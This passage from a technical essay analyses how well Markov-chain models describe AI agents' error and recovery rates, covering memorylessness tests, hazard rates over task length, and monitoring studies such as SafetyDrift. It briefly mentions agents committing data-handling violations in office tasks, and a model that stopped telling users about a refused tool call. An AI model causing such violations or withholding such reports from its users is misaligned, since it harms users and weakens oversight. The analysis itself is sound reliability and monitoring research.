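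Memorylessness allows the next step to depend on the current state. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studied runs in which 22 models each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. A tool was on the usual path for a task if more than half of the successful runs used it. After a call to any other tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too. A chain with the states "on path" and "off path" can represent this exactly. It also predicts that the excess shrinks to about 5 points after two calls (0.227 squared) and about 1 point after three. A slower decline would violate memorylessness.

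### Errors that make later errors more likely

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with planted errors mentioned earlier. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes could not lower the score just by carrying over.

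Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect when the record contained no errors, but they also got worse when it did. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing old reasoning from the context may help.

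This result alone doesn't rule out a first-order chain with the states "last answer right" and "last answer wrong". If half the planted answers are wrong, the last one is wrong half the time, so accuracy would fall even if it depended only on the last turn. A further experiment gives stronger evidence against such a chain, because Gemma3 12B did better when it was given only the most recent turns. The last turn was included either way, so the earlier turns must have been doing harm, through either their errors or their length.

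Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption more directly in *The Cost of Failure*, using ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They stopped runs by the model Qwen3-8B partway and continued each one from the same state of the house, with the same number of actions left. In some copies, they first added failed actions to the record. The simulator had rejected these actions, so the house had not changed. Three such failures lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points, while three harmless turns of the same length lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9. Across all settings, failures lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than harmless text did.

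The three-state chain would give all these copies the same label, so this clearly violates memorylessness. But the violation is much smaller than ordinary runs would suggest. In those runs, success was 40.1% when the record held no failed actions and 6.7% when failed actions made up at least 40% of it. Most of that gap probably reflects task difficulty.

Seeing earlier mistakes can make a reasoning model less accurate. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem along with one or two wrong attempts at it, and told them to check the attempts first. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong attempt cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89% to 88% on the same problems, and from 91% to 85% on problems from another competition. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not generally restore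 their accuracy.

The two experiments bear on different transitions, which could explain their apparent disagreement about reasoning. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers to earlier questions, which mostly affect q, the probability of a new error. Cheng and colleagues showed models a failed attempt at the same problem they had to solve. This is closer to an agent trying to repair its own error, so it bears more on r.

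History might also help agents repair errors. Besides the higher repair rate for errors of a familiar type, *When to Intervene?* reports how quickly agents made their repairs. Among pairs of repaired errors, the later repair took no more steps than the earlier one in 63.5% of cases. Chance could explain this without any learning, because repairs are short and ties are common. If both repairs came from the same geometric distribution, with a median of two steps, the figure would be between 58% and 67%. For errors of the same type, the figure was 79.4%, which is higher than chance would give but could come from one easy mistake made many times.

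If errors do raise q, short tests will overestimate expected life. Suppose the first error doubles q from 0.03 to 0.06 for the rest of the episode, even after a repair, with r = 0.25 and b = 0.05. Expected life falls from 220 steps to 137, but an estimate based on tests that stop before the second error would still be 220, because those tests include only the lower q.

### A model of contaminated retries

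Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, built this kind of dependence into a small model of an agent that retries a failed task with the failed attempt still in its context. An attempt consists of T steps, all of which must succeed. Each step fails with probability ε₀ in the first attempt and with a higher probability, ε₁, in every later one. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T the first time and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T after that, and

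success within K attempts = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

The model is itself a first-order chain over attempts, because its state includes whether an attempt has already failed.

Yang fitted the model to published figures for Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of real software issues on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts, each with the first attempt's success rate, would have solved 98.6%. To match the 81.2%, the success rate of each retry, p₁, must be 11.3%. With eight steps per attempt, the per-step error rate in retries, ε₁, is then about 7.1 times the first attempt's rate, ε₀.

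The model fits Verdent's result almost perfectly because Yang solved for one unknown from one number. Task difficulty could produce the same result without any contamination, because the issues left after the first attempt are the hard ones. Yang's data on USEagent, which starts each retry afresh, show how large this effect can be. USEagent solved 33.2% of issues on its first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas five independent attempts at the first-attempt rate would have solved 86.7%. Fitting the contamination formula to those figures, again with eight steps, gives a ratio of 2.2, although nothing from a failed attempt was left in the context. Yang acknowledges that the model leaves out correlated difficulty, so the ratio of 7.1 does not measure contamination.

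The paper also derives a best number of steps per attempt for a fixed total budget, but that number does not follow from its formula. Shorter attempts are more likely to succeed, and the budget allows more of them, so the shortest possible attempt is always best under the formula.

### Hard errors hidden among easy ones

Suppose 80% of errors are easy, with a recovery probability of 0.5 per step, and 20% are hard, with a recovery probability of 0.02. Both kinds end in final failure with probability 0.05 per step. The analyst gives both kinds the same label.

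An easy error lasts 1/0.55 = 1.8 steps on average and ends in recovery 91% of the time. A hard one lasts 1/0.07 = 14.3 steps and ends in recovery 29% of the time. The average error therefore lasts 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 14.3 = 4.3 steps, and 78% of errors end in recovery. Dividing recoveries by steps in error gives a pooled r of 0.784/4.31, or about 0.18. With this r, the failure probability per error is 0.05/(0.18 + 0.05), or 22%, which correctly matches the share of errors that don't end in recovery.

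Now suppose the analyst sees only the first five steps of each error. By then nearly all the easy errors are over, but 70% of the hard ones are still going. The average error contributes 2.30 observed steps and 0.73 recoveries, so the estimate of r rises to 0.32 and the estimated failure probability per error falls to 14%. The analyst has followed the usual rule for censored runs by counting only the transitions in the log, and the cut-off doesn't depend on risk. That would be enough to avoid bias in a memoryless process, but these estimates are biased because the missing steps belong mostly to hard errors.

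The table compares the true process with the two fitted chains, for an agent with q = 0.03 and no task to finish.

| Quantity | True process | Chain from complete episodes | Chain from five steps per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery probability per step | 0.50 or 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Errors that end in failure | 22% | 22% | 14% |
| Expected life | 175 steps | 175 steps | 266 steps |
| Survive 100 steps | 58% | 57% | 69% |
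| Survive 1,000 steps | 0.24% | 0.29% | 2.2% |
| Failure after five steps without repair | 65% | 22% | 14% |

The chain from complete episodes does well on most rows. Its expected life is exactly right, because that depends only on the average time between errors, the average length of an error (m) and the share of errors that end in failure (f):

expected life = (1/q + m)/f = (33.3 + 4.3)/0.216 = 175 steps

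More generally, a chain fitted to complete episodes reproduces their observed success rate and average length even if the process has a long memory, as the proof from transition counts showed. Both figures carry over to deployment if the tasks and the way episodes end stay the same. The chain may not reproduce the probability of surviving to a given step, and its estimate is accurate here partly because errors are short compared with the episode.

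The fitted chain is badly wrong on the last row. Of the errors still unrepaired after five steps, 90% are hard, so the probability that an unrepaired error ends in failure is 65%. The chain gives 22%, the same as for a new error. An operator deciding whether to stop an agent that has been stuck for a while needs the 65% figure.

A chain with a single recovery probability r also cannot show which improvements would lengthen expected life most. Raising the recovery probability of easy errors by 25 points, from 0.5 to 0.75, lengthens expected life from 175 to 193 steps. Raising that of hard errors by only two points, from 0.02 to 0.04, lengthens it from 175 to 201.

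A simple chain may also correctly predict average accuracy over many turns. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which users repeatedly told a model to "think again". The accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, fell by about 10% over nine turns, and a Markov chain modelled such changes well. The chain predicted that the model's long-run accuracy would be about 8% below its first-turn accuracy. But a chain can fit the averages even if some questions are permanently hard and others permanently easy, so this is weak evidence that the next answer in any one conversation depends only on the current one.

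In the example, neither kind of error gets harder to repair with time. Yet the recovery probability of the errors still open falls from 40% at the first step to 7% after five steps without repair, and then towards 2%, because the easy errors disappear. An analyst who saw only how long errors lasted and how they ended could not tell this apart from a single kind of error that becomes harder to repair. The difference matters in practice because acting sooner helps only if errors do get harder. When Hu and colleagues restarted agents further from the same error, fewer recovered, which is some evidence that they do.

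### Tests of order

A second-order chain lets the next state depend on the current state and the one before it. The standard way to compare it with a first-order chain is a likelihood-ratio test, for which the statisticians T. W. Anderson and Leo Goodman worked out the theory for Markov chains in 1957. Let n_hij be the number of times the log moves from state h to i and then to j. Let p_hij be the share of moves from i that go to j when the state before i was h, and p_ij the share regardless of what came before. The statistic is

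G = 2 × Σ n_hij × ln(p_hij / p_ij)

If the process is first-order, the two shares differ only by chance, and G follows a chi-squared distribution. For the mixture of easy and hard errors, 100 complete errors give about 100 first steps in error, of which 40 lead to recovery, and 331 later steps, of which 38 lead to recovery. G for the "in error" row is then about 38.5, well above the 5% threshold of 6.0, so the test rejects the first-order chain. With the same proportions but only ten errors, G would be 3.9 and the test would not reject the chain, so passing the test on a small sample is weak evidence that the process is first-order.

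The Akaike information criterion (AIC) uses the same likelihoods but adds 2 points for each free parameter, and a lower value is better. The second-order model has two extra parameters here, which add 4 points, but its AIC is still 34.5 points lower with 100 errors. With ten errors, the first-order model's AIC is lower by a fraction of a point.

TraceToChain uses the AIC alongside its test on success times because that test can miss second-order dependence. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* simulated 15 sets of runs from a chain with strong second-order dependence. The test on success times accepted a first-order chain for all 15 sets, while the AIC rejected it for all 15, by 1,310 to 1,540 points. On 30 sets from a true first-order chain, the two tests together made no false rejections.

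Success times may look normal even when transitions depend on history, because a process can visit its intermediate states in an unusual order and still finish at the usual times. This is especially likely if every state has a similar chance of ending the run. The margins in this simulation were very large, so it doesn't show how well the AIC would detect the weaker dependence that real agents may have.

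These tests look back only one extra step. If an agent made an error at step 10, repaired it at step 12 and has worked correctly since, by step 30 its last two labels match those of an agent that never erred. The tests would therefore mostly miss a lasting effect of old errors on q. A more direct check is to estimate q separately before the first error and after the first repair, preferably within the same task, because differences in task difficulty would also make the two estimates differ.

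Rejecting memorylessness doesn't show why the past is informative. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) modelled conversations with two-state chains that recorded whether each answer showed a behaviour such as refusing or making a false statement. The two probabilities of staying in the same state add up to 1 if the previous answer makes no difference, and their sum was between 1.12 and 1.59 on average across three open models. Answers two and three turns back also had some influence, though less.

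But consecutive questions in these conversations were deliberately similar, so if one question led to a refusal, the questions next to it usually would too. When Simhi and colleagues compared one model's answers to the same questions after different histories, the sums were only between 1.03 and 1.20. Some of the apparent memory therefore probably came from the similarity of the questions.

### SafetyDrift: a state that accumulates history

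*SafetyDrift* tries to make the current state sufficient by storing part of the history in it. Two of the three parts of the state described earlier are running maximums: the most sensitive data the agent has seen and the most powerful kind of tool it has used. If an agent reads a confidential file at step 2, its state still reflects that at step 20. The third part is whether the agent's actions can be undone. The three parts have 60 possible combinations, which Dhodapkar and Pishori reduced to five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. They recorded their 357 episodes by running Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, usually about nine times each.

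This reduction discards some of the history that the state was meant to keep. An agent that has only read sensitive data is at the mild level, and so is one that has read ordinary internal data and written a file. If each then sends an email that it can't unsend, the first has committed a violation under the researchers' rules, while the second is still at the mild level. How an agent reached the mild level therefore helps to predict what happens next.

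A chi-squared test rejected the first-order chain at p below 0.001. The first-order chain predicted the next risk level correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the second-order chain and 83.6% for the third-order chain. In the fitted first-order chain, the most likely next level is always the current one, so the model always predicts no change, and its 75.3% accuracy is the share of steps in which the level stayed the same.

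The second-order chain predicted violations no better than the first-order chain. On the 72 test episodes, both flagged 94.7% of the episodes that ended in a violation and 11.8% of those that did not. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that the extra memory has no practical benefit for this purpose at the threshold they chose.

However, the test could hardly have found a benefit. Each kind of task had its own chain, and the kind of task nearly determined the outcome. All 100 communication episodes ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling episodes, but only 6 of the other 157 did. A rule that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every communication and data-handling episode would catch 97% of the violations and wrongly flag 12% of the safe episodes. Both chains did about as well as this rule. The result shows that a statistically clear breach of memorylessness can leave one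 prediction unchanged, but it gives little reason to expect the same where the kind of task reveals less about the outcome.

When all the tasks are pooled, the chance of a violation within five steps is also, oddly, higher for the mild level (46.3%, as given earlier) than for the critical level (29.5%). The researchers explain that mild levels occur disproportionately in communication and research tasks, which always ended in violations. The mild level therefore partly reflects the type of task, just as an "in error" state can combine easy and hard errors.

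### Remedies and what they cost

The most obvious remedy is to add the missing information to the state. An analyst can split "in error" into noticed and unnoticed errors, or "clean" into before and after the first error. The fitted chain is then first-order again, and all the matrix formulas still work. But each state has fewer visits, so its estimates are less precise. Splitting the 20 failures in the earlier example evenly would raise the relative standard error of b from 22% to 32% in each half.

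A higher-order chain does the same thing less selectively. A chain with five transient and two absorbing states has 30 free probabilities. Its second-order version has 150 and its third-order version has 750, most of which apply to histories that rarely occur.

Adding states doesn't always improve prediction. When Dhodapkar and Pishori dropped data exposure from their state, next-level accuracy rose by seven points. They kept data exposure anyway, because without it the model could not distinguish running code on public data from running code with credentials. Next-state accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing states, especially if coarser states are easier to predict only because they change less often.

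A semi-Markov model is better suited to errors that become harder to repair. It lets the recovery and failure probabilities depend on how long the agent has been in its current state, and restarts the count when the state changes. The analyst estimates a separate r for the first step in error, the second, and so on. Few errors last long enough to provide data for the later values. In the example of easy and hard errors, about 15 of every 100 errors are still open after five steps, and about 10 are after ten steps. Grouping durations, say into steps 1–2, 3–10 and beyond, gives steadier estimates but assumes constant probabilities within each group. The model does not help if old errors raise q after a repair, because it keeps no record of them once the agent returns to "clean".

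A hidden Markov model treats the labels as incomplete evidence about states that nobody observes directly. In the example, it would have two hidden kinds of error and would estimate how common each is and how often each recovers. During an episode, it would also update the probability that an error is hard, which gives an operator the forecast that a single r cannot. That probability is 20% for a new error and rises to 34% after one step without repair and 90% after five.

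Fitting such a model is harder than counting transitions. The usual algorithm alternates between guessing the hidden states and re-estimating the probabilities, and it can reach different answers from different starting points. The estimates for hard errors are also based on little data, since only 20 of the 100 errors in the example are hard and only about six of those end in recovery. The analyst must also choose the number of hidden states, and an added state may describe a few odd episodes rather than a pattern that will recur.

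The hidden states need their own test of memorylessness. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes a model of this kind for language model reasoning and two such checks. The first compares first- and second-order chains using a criterion similar to the AIC, and the first-order chain scored better in the large majority of runs by reasoning models. The second compares the square of the one-step transition matrix with the actual two-step probabilities, which are equal in a first-order chain. With the easy and hard errors merged, squaring the matrix predicts that 60% of agents in error will be in error two steps later, while the true figure is 65%. Both checks may be too lenient when applied to inferred states, because the procedure that infers the states often already assumes a first-order chain.

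Developers can also change the agent so that less of its past affects it. Sinha and colleagues did this by shortening the context, which worked because their task needed only the last total. In the household simulation, Wang, An and colleagues found that deleting one failed action from the record raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, though part of the gain may come from the shorter record. But most agents need some of their history, including some of their failures. When Woo and colleagues replaced a refused call in the conversation with a note, Llama-3.3-70B almost stopped reporting the refusal to the user.

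## Stationarity: whether the probabilities stay the same across steps and tasks

Stationarity is the assumption that q, r and b have the same values at every step, and the same values in deployment as in the test. A memoryless chain can still violate it. For example, if an agent's chance of making an error were 3% at step 10 and 6% at step 500, regardless of what had happened before, no single value of q would describe it.

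Textbooks also call a distribution over states "stationary" if it stays the same from one step to the next. An absorbing chain reaches such a distribution only when every episode has ended. This is separate from whether its transition probabilities are constant.

The hazard can change during an episode even when the transition probabilities are stationary. With q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, the hazard of an agent that starts clean rises from zero to a long-run value of 0.46%. If the same agent starts in error, perhaps because its instructions contain a false statement, its hazard is 5% at the first step, 2.7% at the third and 0.6% at the tenth, before settling at the same 0.46%. In both cases the three probabilities are fixed and only the share of episodes in error changes. To test stationarity, an analyst therefore needs to look at the transitions out of each state. Most of the debate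 about whether agents' failure rates change during a task has relied on final outcomes alone.

### The half-life debate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each one. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by that estimate, at which its success rate falls to one half. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

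This model has only one free parameter, so it predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in that data, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the estimates were.

Ord also suggested that the hazard is constant because a task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Ord inferred from this that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But a constant hazard does not imply poor recovery. In the three-state chain, an agent with r = 0.25 recovers from five errors out of six, yet its survival is almost exactly exponential after the first dozen steps.

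In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the claim. What changed Ord's mind was another analyst's fit of Weibull curves to METR's data. A Weibull survival curve has the form

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls with time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model. It was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

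The revision matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, changing k from 1 to 0.6 raises the success rate on four-hour tasks from 6% to 20%, but lowers it on 15-minute tasks from 84% to 74%. The 99% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time, falls from 52 seconds to 3 seconds. Ord adds that the log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. The data therefore provide very little information about the task lengths at which agents are highly reliable.

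Both of Ord's accounts treat the curve of success against task length as the survival curve of a single process, but the points on that curve come from different tasks. Ord warned in a 2025 footnote that some tasks may have a higher hazard per minute than others, and that averaging over them would make the hazard appear to fall.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Suppose that half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 0.01 per step and the other half 0.001, and that neither hazard ever changes. The average chance of surviving 1,000 steps is

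(0.99^1000 + 0.999^1000)/2 = (0.00004 + 0.36770)/2 = 0.18

The average hazard is 0.0055. An agent that faced this hazard at every step would survive 1,000 steps with probability 0.9945^1000, or 0.004, which is about 1/45 of the correct value.

| Steps survived | Share of surviving episodes on hard tasks | Hazard at the next step | True survival | Survival at a constant 0.0055 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
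| 0 | 50% | 0.55% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 29% | 0.36% | 64% | 58% |
| 200 | 14% | 0.23% | 48% | 33% |
| 500 | 1% | 0.11% | 31% | 6% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 0.10% | 18% | 0.4% |

The pooled hazard falls because the agent soon fails on most of the hard tasks, leaving mainly easy ones. Mixing easy and hard tasks makes the pooled data look as if the process had memory, as mixing easy and hard errors does.

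In practice, an analyst would estimate the hazard by dividing failures by steps, and the result would depend on how long the tests ran. Tests that stop after 100 steps give a hazard of 0.46%, which predicts 1% survival at step 1,000, when the true figure is 18%. Tests that run until every episode fails give 0.18%, which predicts 16% survival at step 1,000, close to the true figure, but 83% at step 100, when the true figure is 64%.

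The 18% is an average over easy and hard tasks. The agent survives 1,000 steps on 37% of easy tasks and on almost no hard ones. The figure also assumes that difficulty stays the same for the whole episode. If a 1,000-step deployment instead consists of ten 100-step tasks, each equally likely to be easy or hard, survival is 0.635^10, or about 1%. The pooled hazard from the 100-step tests is about right in this case, because the agent keeps getting new hard tasks.

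### What success by length cannot show

In November 2026, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that curves of success against length cannot separate a hazard that falls within tasks from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. A Weibull curve with k below 1 is exactly what results from averaging constant-hazard curves with a suitable spread of hazards. The same is true of the log-logistic curve,

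S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon, as long as β is at most 1. With β = 1, for example, the hazards follow an exponential distribution across tasks. The fits that persuaded Ord are therefore compatible with a constant hazard on every task.

A fitted Weibull shape below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Zhao's model gives all tasks the same pattern of hazard over time, with shape k, and multiplies it by a difficulty factor for each task. This factor, called a frailty in survival analysis, has the same distribution at every task length. Under these assumptions, any k at or above the fitted shape can produce the same survival curve. With a fitted shape of 0.6, k could be any value from 0.6 up, including 1 (a constant hazard) or 2 (a rising one). When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards (k = 1) and varying difficulty, a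 Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53.

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon gives a quick check on β. In a log-logistic curve, β is at most 1 exactly when this ratio is at most one quarter. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, put β very close to 1. In Zhao's model, that is consistent with constant or rising hazards within tasks and almost rules out falling ones, although two noisy estimates are not enough to settle the question.

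Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2. It seems more likely that METR's tasks in this range happen to be about equally hard than that agents almost never fail between the second and the thirtieth minute of a task, as the results would imply if read as a survival curve. Human time doesn't reliably track the number of steps either. Khanal and colleagues report that document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. An agent with the same hazard per step on both kinds of task would then have a different hazard per minute of human time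 on each.

### Two runs of the same task

Running each task more than once shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the easy and hard tasks above each take 200 steps, the agent survives 13% of runs on hard tasks and 82% on easy ones, or 48% overall. If all the tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both survive 0.48², or 23%, of the time. Because the tasks differ, both runs survive (0.13² + 0.82²)/2, or 34%, of the time. The excess over 23% measures how much the tasks differ.

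Double successes can also show whether the hazard changes within a task. If each task has a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to survive two 200-step runs of a task as one 400-step run, because both expose it to the same hazard 400 times. In the example, both chances average 34%. If the hazard fell during a run, the second 200 steps of a long run would be safer than a fresh start, so the agent would be more likely to survive one 400-step run than two 200-step runs. If the hazard rose, the agent would be less likely to survive the single long run.

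Zhao turns this into an estimate of k. In the frailty model, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed equals the chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds. The multiplier is 2 for a constant hazard, 4 for k = 0.5 and 1.4 for k = 2.

METR's data contain strong signs that tasks differ from one another. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an AI system either succeeded on all its runs of a task or failed on all. If runs were independent and success depended only on the system and the task's human time, the share would be about 60%. Zhao also cites a fit by Merlet Echavarría in which the 50% horizon for four successes out of four is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one success. If hazards were constant within tasks, it would be four times shorter, so in Zhao's model the smaller gap suggests a rising hazard.

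Zhao then applied the two-run method to METR's two public releases of individual runs, which cover 170 and 228 tasks, with 155 tasks in both. No model had a confidence interval entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard in any valid specification. Many of the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, had intervals entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard. The table counts these models under three choices of data.

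| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All repeated runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Only pairs of runs started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with human times measured in trials | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5, the estimate of k was about 3.7 in the older release and 2.2 in the newer one.

These results require that runs of the same task be independent, that the distribution of difficulty be the same for short and long tasks, that decisions to rerun a task not depend on earlier results, and that the log-logistic curve fit. A server fault that spoils two runs at once would violate independence, look like a difference in difficulty and push the estimate towards a rising hazard. The second row of the table guards against faults within a batch of runs. Zhao's direct test for such faults would usually have missed a modest correlation. In the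 last row, the evidence from the newer release disappears when tasks with estimated human times are left out, and Zhao has not identified the reason.

Interpreting k as a change in hazard within a run also requires the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps set as a short task. Zhao found violations of this assumption in controlled experiments. If longer tasks are harder from the start, k would exceed 1 even if the hazard stayed constant during each run. The reanalysis therefore removes the main evidence for a falling hazard, but its evidence for a rising one depends on the prefix assumption. Zhao adds that failing to detect a falling hazard is not evidence against one.

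Even if the hazard did rise within tasks, the transition probabilities could still be fixed. In the three-state chain with constant q, r and b, a clean agent fails only after it makes an error and then doesn't repair it. Its chance of having failed therefore grows roughly as the square of the number of steps over the first few steps, which corresponds to a Weibull shape of 2.

### Reports of faster-than-geometric decline

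Mixing tasks with different constant hazards always makes the pooled curve fall more slowly than a geometric curve. A faster fall, which two studies report, is therefore stronger evidence against constant hazards than a slower one.

Khanal and colleagues ran 23,392 episodes and concluded that success falls faster than independent errors at a constant rate would predict. For instance, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones. Khanal and colleagues treated long tasks as about four times as long as short ones, which gives a prediction of 0.758^4, or 33%. But their short tasks take people at most 5 minutes and their long ones take 30 to 120, so by human time a long task is at least six times as long. With a factor of six, the prediction is 19%, and success falls more slowly than a constant error rate would predict.

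Even with a factor of four, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the geometric prediction. Comparing short with medium tasks gives the claim more support, since six of the ten models fell below a prediction based on a factor of two. Mistral Nemo had one of the largest shortfalls, with success falling from 53.5% to 12.1%. That drop would be geometric if medium tasks were 3.4 times as long as short ones, which could well be true because short tasks take up to 5 minutes and medium tasks take 5 to 30 minutes.

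Average success across the ten models then rose slightly, from 50.5% on long tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. A survival curve cannot rise, so the length groups must differ in something besides length. Khanal and colleagues also report that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of short episodes and 25% of very long ones before completing the first subtask. They attribute this to errors that lead to further errors. Another explanation is that the first subtask of a very long task is harder, and end-of-task results are not enough to distinguish the two.

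Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, controlled length better by testing nine models on synthetic tasks with a set number of dependent steps, from 2 to 32, in 10,664 runs. A geometric curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard.

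Average accuracy can fall across steps even if the chance of a first error stays constant, because the average includes steps taken after an agent has already gone wrong. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making its first error at each step and never recovers. Its average accuracy is 90% over steps 1 to 10 and 60% over steps 21 to 30. Mittal notes that agents in the study rarely recovered. Testing whether the chance of a first error changes would require counting only the steps up to each run's first error.

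Mittal's projections are a further sign of mixing. The paper gives an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success on 8-step tasks, but a constant reliability of 0.61 would give only 2% (0.61^8). The projections probably average separate curves for different models and tasks, some of them close to perfect. Projected success falls by about 2.2% per step between 8 and 15 steps, but by only 0.3% per step between 30 and 100, much like the pooled hazard in the mixing example.

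One of Mittal's tasks does provide evidence against fixed probabilities. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each one to find the next. In any chain with fixed probabilities, an agent that starts clean can be clean after 2n steps by being clean after n steps and again n steps later. The chance of this is the square of the chance of being clean after n steps, and any other route adds to it. So

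P(clean after 2n steps) ≥ P(clean after n steps)²

Averaging over easy and hard tasks cannot reverse the inequality. If reaching the target after n hops roughly means being clean at step n, Qwen2.5-72B's results clearly violate it. Its success rate was 87% at 8 hops, so the inequality requires at least 76% at 16 hops, but the rate was 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero. The reported rates look like they come from about 15 trials each, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Either these agents became less reliable as the run went on, or the 16-hop task was harder from its first hop.

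### Tests on the transition counts

An analyst with step-labelled rollouts can test stationarity more directly by fitting the chain separately to early and late steps. The likelihood-ratio test for memory also applies here, with the period replacing the previous state. Suppose an agent makes 40 errors in its first 2,000 clean steps and 80 in the next 2,000. The statistic is 14.0, far above the 5% threshold of 3.8, so the test rejects a constant q. Changes in b are harder to detect because final failures are rare. If 20 failures in 400 steps in error split into 7 early and 13 late, the statistic is only 1.9, although the estimate of b has nearly doubled.

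Late steps come only from episodes that lasted long enough to reach them, so in a comparison of early and late steps, a difference between tasks can look like a change over time. In the mixing example, the pooled hazard is 0.46% over the first 100 steps and 0.29% over the next 100, although each task's hazard is constant. Comparing early and late steps within repeated runs of the same task avoids this problem.

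Fitting each type of task separately is at least as important, as the contrast between SafetyDrift's communication and debugging tasks showed. The differences between task types can also vary by model. On Khanal and colleagues' longer tasks, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 68% of web research episodes and 12% of software engineering ones, while GLM-4.5 Air succeeded in 50% and 77%. Separate fits also let an analyst reweight the results if the deployment has a different mix of tasks from the test. Repeated runs then show whether large differences remain between tasks of the same type. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the gap between the observed rate of repeated success and the rate expected under independence as a sign of such hidden differences.

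Each version of the agent also needs its own fitted chain, and a version includes the agent's memory as well as its model. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested agents that kept a memory across 50 to 200 sessions. Accuracy on questions about earlier sessions tended to fall as sessions accumulated, even though the model's weights never changed. Replacing the model that maintained the memory made some agents lose facts they had previously kept, while agents that searched a store of past records were almost unaffected. Zhu and colleagues compared each replacement with an otherwise identical run without one. Their scores measure recall and do not give values for q, r or b, but an agent that has forgotten a fact is more likely to act on a false belief. A chain fitted to fresh agents may therefore not describe the same agents after months of use.

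Splitting the data in all these ways reduces precision, as adding states does. With two periods, two types of task and two versions, 20 failures become an average of 2.5 per group, and the relative standard error of b rises to 63%. Partial pooling is a compromise in which each group's estimate starts near the overall average and moves away from it as the group's own data accumulate. Nguyen and Fithian apply it to task difficulty. Their model predicts a task's difficulty from its human time and its family of similar tasks, then adjusts the prediction using the results on that task. The model predicted success on unseen task families better than a standard logistic fit. In a safety case, partial pooling can understate the risk of a rare but hazardous type of task, because it pulls the estimate for that type towards the safer average until the test includes enough failures of that type.

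## Whether a short episode behaves like the start of a long one

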